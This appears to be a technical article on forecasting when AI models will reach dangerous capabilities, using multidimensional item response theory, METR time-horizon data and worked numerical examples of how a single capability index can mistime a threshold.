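On the Lab's earlier index, which used one ability and excluded the eight benchmarks, AI models passed domain experts in 2025. In the four-ability refit, that date is too late for science and too early for fluid intelligence. The science result needs a narrow reading, though, because the Lab thinks tests like WMDP reward breadth of recall more than the ability to do research. On WMDP's chemistry questions, domain experts scored only 43%, against 81% for the best AI model.

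Very little data supports the dates for experts on the other two abilities. None of the 13 domain-expert scores comes from ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 or VPCT, so the estimate of their fluid intelligence depends heavily on the rule that they are at least as good as skilled generalists, who scored 98% on ARC-AGI. Committees of domain experts have three scores, one on FrontierMath and two on professional questions in finance and law, but none on the long tasks that define agentic capabilities. The rule can place experts above generalists but never below them, which partly builds in a later crossing date for experts.

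The rising trend also comes partly from the Lab's assumption that new releases tend to improve. Restricting the forecasts to AI models with well-estimated abilities limits this effect, but the Lab also included selected frontier releases that did not meet this requirement. The 95% intervals are wide, reaching as far as 2035 across the six runs.

The Lab made no forecast for legacy question answering. The eight benchmarks that define this ability most purely have scores only for AI models from mid-2024 or earlier, and most of those models already scored around 90%. Estimates of a newer model's legacy ability therefore rest on the assumption about its release series. People rank above AI models on this ability, but only in comparison with old models. Legacy question answering may look like a separate ability partly because only older models took these tests. Running the tests on current AI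 models would show whether it is a separate ability.

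## What a second dimension does to a forecast along one axis

The four-ability refit gives each ability its own crossing date, but most forecasters extrapolate a single index. If AI models differ in more than one ability, that index measures a weighted mix of those abilities, which psychometricians call the reference composite. A forecast of this mix can be accurate for years and then fail when one of the abilities starts improving faster or slower.

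### How items and test-takers set the mix

Suppose a test has 90 general items and 10 hacking items, all equally hard. Under the Rasch model, estimated ability depends only on the total score, so it is roughly 0.9θ₁ + 0.1θ₂, where θ₁ is general ability and θ₂ is hacking ability. Under the two-parameter model, the weight on hacking ability can be below 0.1, because the fit gives low discriminations to items that correlate weakly with the majority.

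Wang worked out the general rule in the mid-1980s. Let A be the matrix of the items' weights on each ability, and let L be a matrix square root of the abilities' covariance matrix. The fitted axis is the leading eigenvector of LᵀAᵀAL, the direction in which the test-takers' log-odds of success vary most.

The axis therefore depends on who takes the test as well as on the items. Ackerman and Ma (2025), in *Examining Differential Item Functioning from a Multidimensional IRT Perspective*, give an example with two items, one with weights of 1.3 and 0.4 on two abilities and the other with the same weights reversed. If the group's variance is twice as large in the first ability, the fitted axis lies 29° from the first ability's axis. If the variance is twice as large in the second, that angle is 61°. On the 29° axis, a test-taker who is strong only in the first ability would outrank one who is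 equally strong only in the second. Their order would reverse on the 61° axis. The axis of a capability index could shift in the same way if AI models began to differ mainly in agentic skill.

The mix of abilities that a single scale measures can also change along the scale. Liao, Bolt and Kim (2024), in *Curvilinearity in the Reference Composite and Practical Implications for Measurement*, simulated 10,000 test-takers who answered 20 easier items on one ability and 20 harder items on another. When the abilities correlated at 0.7, the ability tested by the easier items had a weight of 0.62 in the lower half of the fitted scale and 0.35 in the upper half, while the weight of the other ability rose from 0.36 to 0.62. Each weight was nearly the same in both halves when the two sets of items were equally hard. On a real reading test for young children, the weight of letter recognition fell from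 0.44 in the lower half to 0.16 in the upper half, while the weight of decoding words rose from 0.72 to 0.92.

AI benchmarks may well have the same pattern, since many older, easier ones test knowledge and many newer, harder ones test long tasks. If so, one unit of progress near the top of an index would reflect different skills from one unit near the bottom.

A bent axis can still be useful. Carlson (2017), in *Unidimensional Vertical Scaling in Multidimensional Space*, shows that items lying along a curved line in a two-ability space can share a single scale, provided the test-takers' abilities also stay close to that curve. Ackerman (1987), in *A Comparison Study of the Unidimensional IRT Estimation*, ran two estimation programs on simulated answers. When the abilities were uncorrelated, one program produced a clear bend and the other only a slight one, but both produced an almost straight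 axis when the abilities correlated at 0.9. A single index therefore remains meaningful as long as AI models keep improving in the same direction.

### A worked forecast

Suppose an AI model's log-odds of completing a dangerous task are 0.5θ₁ + 0.5θ₂ − 3, where θ₁ and θ₂ are its two abilities. The model has an even chance of success when the task mix, 0.5θ₁ + 0.5θ₂, reaches 3. A forecaster tracks the model with an index, 0.9θ₁ + 0.1θ₂. Both abilities are now 1 and have always been equal, so the index has always equaled the task mix. The forecaster would reasonably put the danger threshold at 3 on the index.

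| Yearly rise in θ₁ | Yearly rise in θ₂ | Date forecast from the index | Date the task mix reaches 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 years | 2 years |
| 1 | 2 | 1.82 years | 1.33 years |
| 1 | 0 | 2.22 years | 4 years |

If θ₂ rises by 2 a year, the index rises by 1.1 a year and takes 1.82 years to gain the necessary 2 units. The task mix rises by 1.5 a year and gains 2 units about six months sooner. If θ₂ stalls, the index reaches 3 nearly two years before the task mix does. When the index reaches 3, the task mix is only 2.11, and the AI model's chance of success is 29% instead of the forecast 50%.

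These forecasts assume that the forecaster knows the index's new speed. Someone who extended the old trend would predict 2 years in every row. The index speeds up or slows down by only 10%, which would also be hard to notice. Ho and colleagues estimate that the frontier advances 0.55 units a year on their scale, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67, so a 10% change would be well within the uncertainty.

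### When the error is large

Let w₂ be the weight of the second ability in the index and v₂ its weight in the task, with both sets of weights adding up to 1. If the abilities rise by r₁ and r₂ a year, the task mix pulls ahead of the index each year by

(v₂ − w₂)(r₂ − r₁).

In the example, this is 0.4 when θ₂ speeds up and −0.4 when it stalls. It is zero if the index and the task give the second ability the same weight, or if both abilities rise at the same rate.

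A forecast can still be accurate when the two abilities grow at different rates, as long as the ratio between the rates stays constant. If θ₂ had always risen twice as fast as θ₁, the task mix would have risen by 1.36 for every unit of the index, and a forecaster with past results on the task could have learned that ratio. The forecast fails when the ratio changes. The error is large only if the second ability matters to the dangerous task, carries little weight in the index, and speeds up or slows down relative to the first.

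A forecaster can also allow for a constant gap between two domains. The research organisation METR measures AI models by their time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with 50% success. In January 2026 it reported that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software and research tasks. At METR's long-run rate of one doubling every six or seven months, computer use would lag by roughly three to four years. That lag stays constant as long as time horizons in both domains keep doubling at the same pace.

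A one-off jump is less serious than a lasting change of pace. If new training raised θ₂ by 1 and both abilities then rose by 1 a year, the true date would be 1.5 years away and the index would give 1.9 years. The gap between the index and the task mix would stay at 0.4.

Random failures, scattered wrong answer keys and unequal discriminations can't cause this error, because they involve no second ability whose pace could change. AI models differ in how much they prefer answer A, but breaking into a network doesn't depend on that preference, and there is no reason to expect it to grow from year to year. Claude's advantage in software is a real difference in skill, but if it stays at a few index points, it shifts a forecast date by only a few months.

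Harmless misfit can still distort the data points that a forecaster extrapolates from. In March 2026, METR reported that replacing all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes lowered the model's estimated time horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. The failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, which pushed its 50% point towards longer tasks.

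### Four curves through the same data

METR's formula for the chance of success is

P = σ(β(log h − log t)),

where t is the time a task takes a person, h is the AI model's time horizon and β is a slope. This resembles the two-parameter model with task length as the difficulty, except that the slope belongs to the AI model instead of the item. METR then fits a straight line to log h over time.

The blog post *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026) reanalysed METR's results up to GPT-5.2 with a Bayesian item model that let tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. It tried four curves for how ability grows over time. The curves fitted about equally well, with total leave-one-out log scores that differed by at most about 6 points. The table gives the average date at which each curve reaches 50% success.

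| Growth of ability | Month-long tasks | 125-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| S-curve that levels off | Almost never | Almost never |

The 125-year horizon comes from a forecast of when AI will automate programming. The straight line and the quadratic give dates ten months apart for month-long tasks, but two and a half years apart for 125-year tasks. All four curves fit the existing AI models well and diverge only beyond them, so a good fit to past data does not validate any of these dates, or any date forecast from a single-ability index.

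In the reanalysis, tasks of the same length also varied greatly in difficulty, which shortens the horizon at 80% success. Suppose half the tasks of some length are two logits easier than average and half are two logits harder. An AI model with an 80% chance on a task of average difficulty would solve 97% of the easier tasks and 35% of the harder ones, or 66% overall. It would reach 80% overall only on shorter tasks. The horizon at 50% success is unaffected, because the model's chances on the easier and harder tasks would be 88% and 12%, which average to 50%.

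METR had reported an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The reanalysis gave 21 minutes for tasks of average difficulty and 0.8 minutes for a random task. Using the random-task definition delays the forecast date for 80% success on month-long tasks by 11 to 20 months, depending on the growth curve.

METR staff replied that their method is closer to the random-task definition than the post's author had claimed. It fits one curve to all the tasks, so their spread in difficulty already flattens it. The author accepted that METR's figure was not the figure for tasks of average difficulty, but doubted that it matched the random-task figure either. METR staff also pointed out that the data go back to GPT-2 in 2019, and guessed that only the straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period. When the author refitted all four curves to the longer series,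 their scores differed by at most about 3 points, although a single smooth curve fit poorly around a kink in the data.

A statistician who works with METR agreed with the random-task definition, but had built a Bayesian version that gave recent AI models 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The results probably disagree because many task lengths are researchers' estimates. Only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had measured human times. The reanalysis treats errors in these estimates as real differences in difficulty, which shortens the 80% horizon, so a reduction from 15 minutes to 0.8 minutes seems too large.

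The reanalysis gives each AI model only one number, so the spread in difficulty is not a second ability. It would be evidence of one if certain AI models kept solving the same kinds of unusually hard task. Claude Opus 4.6 may be an example. Its time horizon fell from about 12 hours to 7 when METR left out tasks with public solutions, almost entirely because of a few optimisation tasks it did very well on. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can matter. But if Opus 4.6 is especially good at optimisation, the newest point on the trend overstated its progress on other work.

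### One axis or separate trends

Estimating separate trends requires more scores per AI model than most data sets contain. A single ability can be estimated from fewer scores and often predicts well. Ho and colleagues took the AI models that had both an ability estimate and a METR time horizon, fitted the relationship between the two on about 60% of them, and predicted the horizons of the rest. The R² was 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 when they predicted from each of the 18 individual benchmarks that had enough data. As with the correlations between benchmarks, much of that accuracy probably comes from general progress over time.

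A single axis can also give the better forecast when it measures slightly the wrong thing. Suppose a dangerous task is 2 units away and AI models approach it at 1 unit a year. A separate trend based on a few scores might have a standard error of 0.3 in its slope, which puts the date 1.5 to 2.9 years away. An index with a standard error of 0.1 narrows that to 1.8 to 2.2 years. But when θ₂ stalls, as in the earlier example, the index's forecast is wrong by 1.8 years. The choice therefore depends on how likely the pace is to change, and developers can change it through reasoning training, specialist training or filtered data.

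The historical evidence mildly supports forecasting along one axis. Ho and colleagues found that a forecast made in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the next year's progress on their index. They attribute the error to reasoning models, which accounted for every later advance of the frontier. But this tested only the forecast of the index, so it provides little evidence about how closely any one dangerous skill followed it. For individual benchmarks where the single-ability assumption is doubtful, Ho and colleagues suggest that extrapolating the benchmark's own scores may be better.

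As a compromise, the forecaster can keep the index and track AI models' residuals from it on tasks like the dangerous one, converting them to logits and plotting them against release date. If the residuals stay level, the forecaster can keep the index forecast. If they rise by 0.4 logits a year, as they would in the example when θ₂ speeds up, the forecaster can add that slope to the trend. This requires estimating only one extra trend, whereas adding a second ability would require estimating it for every AI model.

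### Predicting the newest AI models

METR has compared several success curves by leaving out a family of related tasks, refitting the curve and predicting the missing results. A single slope for all AI models did best. This shows how well a curve predicts new tasks for an AI model that METR has already tested, whereas a forecaster needs to know how well old AI models predict new ones. A suitable check would go as follows:

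1. Before looking at any results, mark the items that resemble the dangerous task.
2. Choose a cut-off date, remove every AI model released after it, and fit the item model to the rest.
3. Keep those item difficulties fixed and estimate each newer AI model's ability from the unmarked items.
4. Predict its results on the marked items and average the residuals.
5. Repeat with earlier cut-off dates to learn how large such errors usually are.

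The third step leaves out the marked items because a strong hacking result would otherwise raise the estimated ability and hide part of the error. It also uses the newer AI model's actual results instead of extending the old ability trend. A forecaster who extended the trend could not tell whether general progress had sped up or hacking had improved faster than general ability.

The warning may come late. In the example where θ₂ rises by 2 a year, the task mix is 0.4 logits ahead of the index after one year. On items with a predicted success rate of 50%, that raises the actual rate by about 10 percentage points. The standard error for one AI model is 5 points with 100 marked items and 8 points with 40, the size of Cybench. Even with 100 items, the gap is only two standard errors, and by then the dangerous threshold is four months away. Testing several unrelated new AI models would give a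 clearer answer sooner, if their developers had all made the same change.

The marked items should include easier ones, such as exploiting a flaw the evaluator has already pointed out, because a lead of 0.4 logits makes little difference on very hard items. On items three logits above the newest AI models' ability, it raises the success rate only from 5% to 7%.
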